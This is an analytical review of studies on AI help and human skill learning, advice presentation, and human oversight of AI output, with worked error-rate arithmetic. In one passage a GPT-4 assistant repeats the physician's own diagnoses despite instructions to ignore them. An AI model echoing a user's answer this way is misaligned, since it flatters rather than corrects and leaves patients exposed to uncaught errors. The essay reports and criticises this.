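People who ask for more help may differ from those who ask for less, so in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much help people requested by deducting points for each request. They had 124 American adults solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some, and then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and each request took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

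All three groups improved with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where AI help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. This order is consistent with never-skilling, but the difference between the highest and lowest figures was not significant by the usual standard. The result for speed was clearer. In the final round, people who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI, although the two groups were equally accurate.

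Once the analysis accounted for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict how much a person improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% less time per puzzle in the final round. Someone who thinks for three minutes and then asks for two positions may learn more than someone who immediately asks for one. However, the statistical support is weak, and the researchers varied only the price, so people still decided when to ask.

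### Medical students reading lung scans

The most careful evidence that AI can teach comes from *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with master's students who had no experience reading scans. The AI outlined a nodule (a suspicious lump in the lung), listed features such as its size and density, and gave a probability that it was cancer.

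In the first experiment, 336 students heard a one-hour lecture and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Afterwards they judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned students to have the AI's information in the workshop (training), while judging the scans (practice), in both or in neither. The last two columns below are approximate because they combine averages and differences that the paper reports.

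| AI available | Accuracy | Cancers found | Harmless nodules recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| In practice only | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| In training only | 71% | 74% | 68% |
| In both | 81% | 84% | 78% |

Students who had AI in both phases came close to the AI's accuracy of 83% and reached the lower end of the range the researchers estimated for experienced radiologists, 78% to 93%. Students who had AI only in training judged the scans without it, so their 3-point advantage over those who never had AI is a small sign of learning.

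Recall, the share of cancers found, fell when students had AI only in training or only in practice, although the fall was of doubtful significance for training alone. With AI only in practice, students missed about nine more cancers per hundred and raised about 23 fewer false alarms per hundred harmless nodules. On a set with equal numbers of cancers and harmless nodules, this does more harm than good if missing a cancer is more than about two and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. In a clinic where most nodules are harmless, the reduction in false alarms would count for more.

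He and colleagues suggest that students who had not trained with the AI hesitated to trust it. These students rejected 23% of its correct predictions, compared with 16% among students who had the AI in both phases. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong predictions. This helps explain why the students who had not trained with the AI found fewer cancers than those who had it in both phases, but not why they found fewer than students who never had it. They may have become more reluctant to call anything cancer after seeing the AI give low probabilities to nodules they found alarming.

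The second experiment tested learning more directly. Another 240 students judged 30 scans, the last 15 without AI. Students who had never had AI got 78% of those 15 right. Students who had used it on the first 15 got 88% and also found more cancers. A third group had seen only the outlined nodule and the probability during the workshop, with no list of features. They got 82%, so these students learned something from the AI even without an explanation.

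The size of the gain depends partly on what help the other students had. He and colleagues describe no feedback during practice apart from the AI's, so students without it were probably guessing without finding out whether they were right. Those with AI got an opinion on each scan that was usually correct. A teacher who revealed the true diagnosis after each scan might have taught them as much or more. The test also came soon after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the students still had the advantage weeks later.

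### Shared errors and second opinions

If all the students in a year learn from the same AI, they might make the same mistakes. Second opinions would then be worth less, because the next doctor would repeat the first one's error. At the hospital in the study, doctors often ask a colleague about a suspicious scan and call in a third if the two disagree. If each doctor is wrong with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. For students without AI, q was 32%, so a majority should have been right about 76% of the time.

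He and colleagues simulated such groups by drawing three students at random and taking the majority of their answers:

| AI available | One student | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| In practice only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| In training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| In both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Without AI, the extra opinions added only two points, because the students tended to misread the same scans. With AI in practice, the extra opinions added eight points. AI in training alone made individual students better, but the extra opinions still added only two points, perhaps because everyone had learned the same rules from the same ten cases.

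Sharing an AI made the students' errors less alike, probably because it removed a mistake most of them were making. Majorities of students without AI called 42% of the harmless nodules cancer, while majorities with AI in practice did so for only 13%. The extra opinions protected less against missed cancers. Majorities missed 18% of cancers without AI and 22% with AI in practice only.

The result also depends on the students judging the scans independently. If all of them had followed the AI, each would have been right on 83% of the scans and wrong on the same five, and a second or third opinion would have added nothing. In the second experiment, students who had practised with the AI and then worked without it made less similar errors than students who had never had it. This is some evidence that they had not all learned its mistakes, although they had practised with it on only 15 scans.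 Real second opinions may be less independent than simulated ones, since a doctor often knows what the first doctor thought.

### Junior eye doctors building software

Beginners sometimes face a task they could hardly start alone. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 64 junior ophthalmologists two weeks to build an AI system that identifies cataracts. Of the 32 who had ChatGPT-3.5, 28 finished, 22 of them without help from engineers. Eight of the other 32 finished, only one of them without engineers' help.

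Two weeks after the project, 41.2% (7 of 17) of the successful ChatGPT users who took a further test completed a new project without a language model. Some of the 28 successful users probably did not take the test. Even if everyone else in the ChatGPT group would have failed, 7 of 32 is well above the one in 32 who completed the original project without ChatGPT or an engineer. The comparison is loose, though, because the people without ChatGPT did not get a second project. Most of the successful users who took the test also could not complete the new project alone. The trial tested programming skill, so it does not show whether AI makes ophthalmologists better at diagnosing cataracts.

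### What separates the results

AI may harm learning when it gives answers and help when it gives evidence to weigh. This explanation fits the lung scans, where students had to turn a probability and an outline into a diagnosis, and the Turkish school, where the plain chatbot gave solutions. It fits two other studies less well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an online study of 274 people practising mathematics, the help was complete worked solutions written by ChatGPT. People who could see them improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people with no help. In the programming trial, the two people who had GPT-4o write their code and then asked it about the code had the highest quiz scores.

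Feedback might matter more. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts a student who copies a solution with a customer-support agent who edits a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts. The support agents kept some of their extra speed when the assistant failed. But feedback alone can't be enough, because everyone in the logic-puzzle study saw the correct solution after each puzzle, and people with cheap help still ended up slower.

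More of the results fit with how much learners reasoned for themselves. Students who copied from the chatbot and programmers who left the coding to AI did little of their own reasoning, while those who asked about concepts did more. However, the AI tutor in the Turkish study left students plenty to work out and still did not raise their exam scores. Independent reasoning may keep AI from harming learning without making it more effective than a textbook.

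The results line up more closely with what people had to learn from when they did not have AI:

| Task | What the AI gave | What people without AI had | Later performance alone, compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, chatbot | Solutions on request | Textbook and notes | Worse |
| School mathematics, tutor | Guidance | Textbook and notes | No clear difference |
| Fractions | Answers on request | Solutions after mistakes | Worse |
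| New code library | Code or explanations | Web search and instructions | Worse |
| Logic puzzles | Part of the answer | Solution after each puzzle | Slower if help was cheap |
| Lung scans, AI in early practice | Probability and features | Probably no feedback | Better |
| Online mathematics | Worked solutions | No help | Better |

AI left learners worse off or no better when people without it had a workable way to learn, and helped when they had little or none. The ophthalmologists partly fit this pattern, since few of those without ChatGPT could finish the project and some of those with it later completed one alone. By contrast, most of the programmers could complete the tasks unaided, and using GPT-4o deprived them of practice they were capable of doing.

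This pattern comes from comparing a handful of trials that also differed in other ways. For example, the medical students could win money for being accurate, while the programmers had an incentive to be quick. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the effects hardly varied with the type of learning task, the length of the study or the AI platform. If the pattern is real, it should appear within a single class. A stuck student with nobody to ask would gain from seeing a worked solution, while a classmate who could have solved the problem in another five minutes would lose by seeing it.

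## How the presentation of advice changes who is harmed

People who follow wrong advice may know too little to reject it, or the advice may come in a form that would mislead almost anyone. Two trials suggest that presentation matters a good deal. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised physicians' diagnostic scores by about 2 points. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, which used the same written cases and a custom version of GPT-4, scores rose by 7 to 10 points (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials (74% and 75%), and the AI alone also scored similarly in both (92% and 89.5%).

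The custom version differed from ordinary GPT-4 mainly in its instructions, which told it to compare its own analysis with the physician's. Physicians also pasted in the whole case, so they couldn't leave out an important symptom. But the physicians in the later trial had more practice with AI (8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), so the better design may not explain the whole difference.

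### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first and revise after seeing it. The trial was too small to detect the 3-point difference between their overall scores (85% and 82%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Years of experience did not significantly affect scores.

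The order also changed the AI's own output. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answer, despite instructions to disregard it, and 3% of the time when it had not received the answer.

An AI that repeats the user's answer gives a poor second opinion. Suppose that a physician is right in 70% of cases and an independent AI in 80%, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis 10% of the time. When the two agree, their diagnosis is right 99% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the physician's diagnosis in half of all cases, a diagnosis they agree on is right only about 80% of the time. The AI also offers the right answer to a mistaken physician in only 12 of every 100 cases, instead of 24. Novices would probably be harmed most, because their first answers are wrong more often. Software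 could avoid the problem by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the user's.

This echo may explain why physicians who answered first did worse on diagnosis and next steps. They may have kept too firmly to their own answers (under-reliance), or the AI may have had less to add. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, where the AI's predictions did not depend on the user's answer, the order made little difference to accuracy. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, so their trial is weak evidence about over-reliance.

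### Requiring a first answer

People who have to answer before seeing advice have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea on 199 laypeople, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table combines these three designs as "delayed advice". Its row for right advice is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

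| Ingredient identified correctly | No AI | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the advice roughly halved the harm from wrong advice, but it also seems to have reduced the benefit of right advice by about 5 points. By these figures, delay improves average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. This threshold is very uncertain because the overall difference between immediate and delayed advice was not significant. The three kinds of delay also did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that having users give a first answer works better than simply making them wait.

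Buçinca and colleagues concluded that delay helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Their evidence comes from the full task, in which participants had to identify the ingredient to replace and choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, delay raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) in identifying the ingredient to replace.

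The evidence is thinner for experts. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, professors of ear medicine adopted its answer in 66% of cases, junior residents in 80% and senior residents in 84%. The professors rejected its answer 26 times, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of those cases. All the clinicians answered first, so the study can't show whether doing so made the professors more stubborn, but it didn't stop them from rejecting good advice.

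Answering first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added 92 seconds per case, about 15%, in an analysis that excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents of mixed reliability and write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better. Requiring everyone to answer first could therefore harm people who are short of time.

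Users may also dislike the extra work. Participants in the meal experiment rated delayed advice as more complex than immediate advice, although they were not significantly less willing to use it. People who liked or trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction might pick one that protects users poorly from the AI's errors. Patients may prefer that physicians get the advice later, since in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment before seeing its output.

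Berger and colleagues tested a way to use first answers without asking anyone to weigh the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, because people were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong. For example, if each person is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, this method is right about 83% of the time. However, 38% of cases would need a second person.

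### Which explanations help

Explanations made laypeople judging moles follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

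| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also right. For the list, the AI's first diagnosis counts as its answer. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

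In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and growths in her liver. The step-by-step answer took the long-standing blindness into account and correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye. The list of five diagnoses put another cancer first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities.

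But GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting one more case right out of 20 than with the single-diagnosis format and three more than with the list. One extra case can add at most about 5 points to radiologists' accuracy, which could explain much of the 7.2-point lead over the single diagnosis. Three could explain the entire 9.7-point lead over the list. On cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. However, that comparison excludes the cases where the format did matter, and a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

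The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who matched a wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake independently. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce over-reliance compared with a single diagnosis. If it helped, it did so by leading radiologists to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice.

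Laypeople probably reacted differently because they were less able to check the explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A radiologist can look for the growths an explanation mentions and knows what else could cause them. A layperson can often confirm only that a sign is present, as with the asymmetrical mole, so checking the explanation may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. No study here gave both groups the same explanations for the same task, so the difference could also come from the tasks.

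Other information may be easier for laypeople to use. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Another approach is to make users question the AI's reasoning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but that exercise was less effective.

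### When the AI withholds advice

An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. This prevents some bad advice, but it may change how people respond to the advice the AI still gives. Wolczynski and colleagues studied this with 455 online participants who made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing an option before the AI responded. One group always received advice. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two decisions. The researchers picked those two decisions at random and used only sound advice, so they tested how people react to missing advice rather than an AI that abstains when unsure.

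On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone. Among people whose self-rated financial skill was in the top 30%, 38.2% accepted the advice if the AI had always advised before, and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. That fall was not significant on its own, but the difference in how the two skill groups responded was. Across all participants the two changes almost exactly cancelled out, so a company that tested only the average effect would have concluded that abstention made no difference.

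Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people welcome a break from AI advice because they have to weigh each recommendation against an opinion they already hold, while less confident people are left with a difficult decision and no help when the AI abstains. When the AI always advised, self-rated experts who had chosen badly became less willing to accept its corrections, with acceptance falling from 57% to 41%. When the AI sometimes abstained, their acceptance did not fall and they reported less mental effort, while other people's effort did not change.

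But reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference among self-rated experts, and the rest is unexplained. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, which suggests that confidence mattered more than skill. Because the advice was never wrong, the study can't show whether the self-rated experts became better at judging advice or just more willing to take it.

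*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that withheld its wrong predictions. The researchers asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The AI estimated the likelihood of each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would have hidden its prediction.

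| | Right treatment decision | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. A system therefore has to distinguish "no prediction" from "no concerns" (the meaning of the green light in the Kenyan clinics). Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors.

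The effects differed between groups of clinicians, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians, and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but only 2 of the 10 for physicians. In both groups, missed treatments remained about 10 points higher than without AI. They were 2 points higher among clinicians who had used such tools before and 13 points higher among those who had not. Familiarity with AI may therefore help people interpret the absence of a prediction, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

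### The design choices compared

| Design choice | Less expert users | More expert users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's analysis comes first | No clear difference by experience | Better diagnoses and next steps among physicians; over-reliance not tested | Weak: one small trial |
| User must answer first | Less over-reliance among laypeople, perhaps more under-reliance; may hurt when time is short | Specialists still reject right advice | Moderate for delayed advice in general, weak for experts |
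| Written or step-by-step explanation | Laypeople follow right and wrong advice more | Radiologists may accept more right advice; no clear change in over-reliance | Moderate for laypeople, weak for experts |
| List of possible diagnoses | Residents gained in the brain MRI study; over-reliance not measured | Possibly more over-reliance among radiologists | Weak: few wrong cases |
| AI sometimes withholds advice | People with low self-rated skill may accept less later advice; clinicians with shorter training avoid much of the harm from wrong predictions | Self-rated experts accept more later advice; physicians avoid little of the harm; both groups of clinicians miss treatments | Moderate for self-rated skill, weak for training |

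## What the evidence implies for people who check AI output

Better presentation can reduce over-reliance but has not removed it, so many organisations also assign an overseer who checks the AI's output and can reject it. The European Union's AI Act will require one for high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess credit or assist the police. This requirement protects people only if overseers notice errors, and in trials wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

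### What EU law requires

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

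*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or specifies how to measure it. A hospital could appoint a senior doctor, explain automation bias to them and give them the power to override the AI, yet not know whether they catch 20% of its errors or 90%.

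These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I), such as software in many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

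A system already on the market before its compliance date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a private company could keep using an unchanged older system without ever meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The same amendment weakened a separate rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures that support such learning.

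### Whether oversight rules give false security

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. The policies may therefore do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use.

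Green gives the example of a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that must never affect the outcome has no purpose.

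Green also argues that overseers take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that the people affected can hold a named person responsible, and that this person can correct some of the AI's errors. Green's evidence partly supports them, since an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania found that staff overrode many of its mistakes. The AI Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, aimed particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. Green's objection that oversight replaces fixing the algorithm therefore applies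 less strongly to the Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to assume when nobody has measured how well overseers perform. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, requiring it to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and to win public approval before using the algorithm. That seems reasonable, because an overseer's usefulness varies greatly with a few quantities that an organisation can measure.

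### How many errors get past an overseer

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The overseer catches a share c of those errors, called the catch rate, and wrongly overturns a share w of the right outputs. If the overseer replaces every error they catch with the right answer, then:

errors reaching the public = e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·w

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and the overseer overturns 2% of the right ones:

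| Catch rate | AI errors missed | Right outputs overturned | Errors reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 60% | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 40% | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| 20% | 400 | 190 | 590 |

If AI output contains 500 errors, each 20-point drop in an overseer's catch rate lets through another 100. Unassisted adenoma detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study, whatever the cause. If an overseer's catch rate fell from 80% by the same proportion, it would drop to about 63%, and about 85 more errors would get through.

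If missing an error and overturning a right output do equal harm, the overseer makes results worse when the catch rate is below w·(1 − e)/e, which is 38% in this example. If missing an error does five times as much harm, even an overseer who catches 8% of errors is worth having.

A better AI does not necessarily make up for a less attentive overseer. For an overseer who checks 10,000 outputs and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct ones, if the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3% but the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 60%, the number of errors reaching the public rises from 290 to 314. A better AI also leaves fewer errors to correct. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same overseer would add 198 errors and could remove at most 100, so checking would increase the total.

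The mammogram readers studied by Dratsch and colleagues show how hard this is. The most experienced had a catch rate of about 45% and a w of about 20%, so they would improve on an AI only if it were wrong more than about 31% of the time. For the least experienced, the threshold would be 50%. The comparison is harsh on the readers, because they were choosing between fine grades of suspicion rather than checking whether the AI had made a serious mistake.

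### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks.

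The trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI sets the number of radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
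| Scan readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The last row is the most important check on safety because it includes cancers that screening missed. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. This range excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

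The trial measured the whole arrangement, so it does not show how often a radiologist catches a cancer to which the AI has given a low score. Such cancers are rare. In an early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 of 244 cancers among the 2,875 women whose scans scored 10. They found six among the 30,464 women who scored 7 or lower, about one per 5,000 scans. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading only these low-scoring scans would find a cancer about once every 100 hours. It must be hard to stay alert for that long, and a hospital could need years to see enough real cancers to tell whether a particular reader was still alert.

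Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's risk score partly because they expected it to bias their readings. A radiologist who knows a scan is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows it is high-risk should miss fewer cancers. This seems to have worked, or at least done no obvious harm, since the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. But they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

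Two features of the trial may have protected against that. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. They also rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans with AI, so they did about half of their sessions without it. If a hospital used the AI for every scan, its radiologists would lose that regular practice, and it might not get the same results after a few years.

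### Loosening review in Utah

The Swedish trial varied the amount of checking by the risk of each scan. Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, reduces checking as the AI treats more patients. Nolla Health's AI can issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

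The change after the 100th patient matters because the physician then reviews prescriptions after they are issued, too late to stop a bad one. Suppose the AI is wrong for 2% of patients and the physician catches 80% of errors. Of the two errors expected among the first 100 patients, the physician will probably stop at least one. All eight errors expected among the next 400 will reach patients, although the physician should find six or seven of them later. If the weekly sample after that covers a tenth of patients, the physician will find only 8% of errors. The physician can use a sample that size to estimate how often the AI is wrong, but it does little to protect individual patients.

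A hundred patients are also too few to establish that the AI is very reliable. If the physician finds no errors among them, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or nearly 4% if the physician catches only 80% of errors. After 500 patients without a detected error, these limits fall to about 0.6% and 0.75%. A long run of approvals looks the same whether the AI has made no mistakes or the physician has stopped looking for them.

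The pilot deals better with Green's worry about blame. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement also lets auditors vetted by the state receive anonymised data for statistical checks. Acne is a sensible place to try this approach because most mistakes with skin treatments do limited harm, but success there would be weak evidence that the approach would work for more dangerous drugs.

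### Designing the overseer's job

The formula implies that an organisation should try to raise the catch rate and keep overseers from overturning correct outputs. Several measures might help, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Choose overseers by tested performance | Proposed |
| Have overseers form an opinion before seeing the AI's | Tested: less over-reliance among laypeople, uncertain for experts |
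| Plant errors to measure catch rates | Used in research trials; only proposed as a routine check |
| Schedule work without AI | Part of the Swedish trial, which did not test whether it preserves skill |
| Add reviewers with different blind spots | Tested in mammography |
| Give high-risk cases more reviewers | Tested in the Swedish trial |
| Reduce review in stages | On trial in Utah |

A selection test should measure both how often a candidate misses the AI's errors and how often they overturn its right outputs. Suppose again that an AI is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases. One candidate catches 80% of the errors but overturns 5% of right outputs, leaving 575 errors, more than the 500 there would be with no overseer. Another catches only 60% but overturns 1%, leaving 295. The first candidate is still better if a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output. Selecting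 by seniority alone would not measure either rate. The Swedish trial let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone, but this rule excluded just one of the 16, so the trial can't show whether the rule helped.

Green also thinks it is promising to have overseers form an opinion before seeing the AI's output, but the extra work may cancel out the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could require this only for high-risk cases and a random share of the rest. The Swedish radiologists formed only partly independent opinions, since they looked at each scan before seeing the AI's marks but already knew its risk score.

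The largest gap in what organisations know is how often overseers miss AI errors, and they could measure this by planting errors on purpose. Ordinary records show the errors that overseers caught, but the ones they missed may never come to light. A hospital could give radiologists old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI scores, then count how many scores they correct. With 50 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 18 points. The hospital would also need to include scans with correct AI scores, to see how many of those the radiologists overturn.

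The planted errors must resemble the plausible mistakes the AI makes, because obvious ones would make overseers look better at catching errors than they are. The hospital also has to make sure nobody acts on a planted error that the overseer misses. Overseers who know that tests are coming may check more carefully, which is useful unless they can tell tests from real cases, in which case the test results will be misleading.

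Scheduled work without AI could preserve skill and show whether it is declining. But the Polish endoscopists also worked some days without AI, and their detection rate on those days still fell, so alternating may not be enough. It also puts patients at risk. In the Swedish trial, screening without AI found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists could avoid most of that risk by practising on old scans, or by committing to a diagnosis before seeing any of the AI's output.

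A second overseer helps most if the two make different mistakes. The next table is for two hypothetical overseers who each catch 80% of errors, overturn 2% of correct outputs, and make mistakes independently of each other. Each missed error counts five times in the last column.

| Arrangement | AI errors missed | Right outputs overturned | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 100 | 190 | 290 | 690 |
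| Two, and either can overturn the AI | 20 | 376 | 396 | 476 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn it | 180 | 4 | 184 | 904 |

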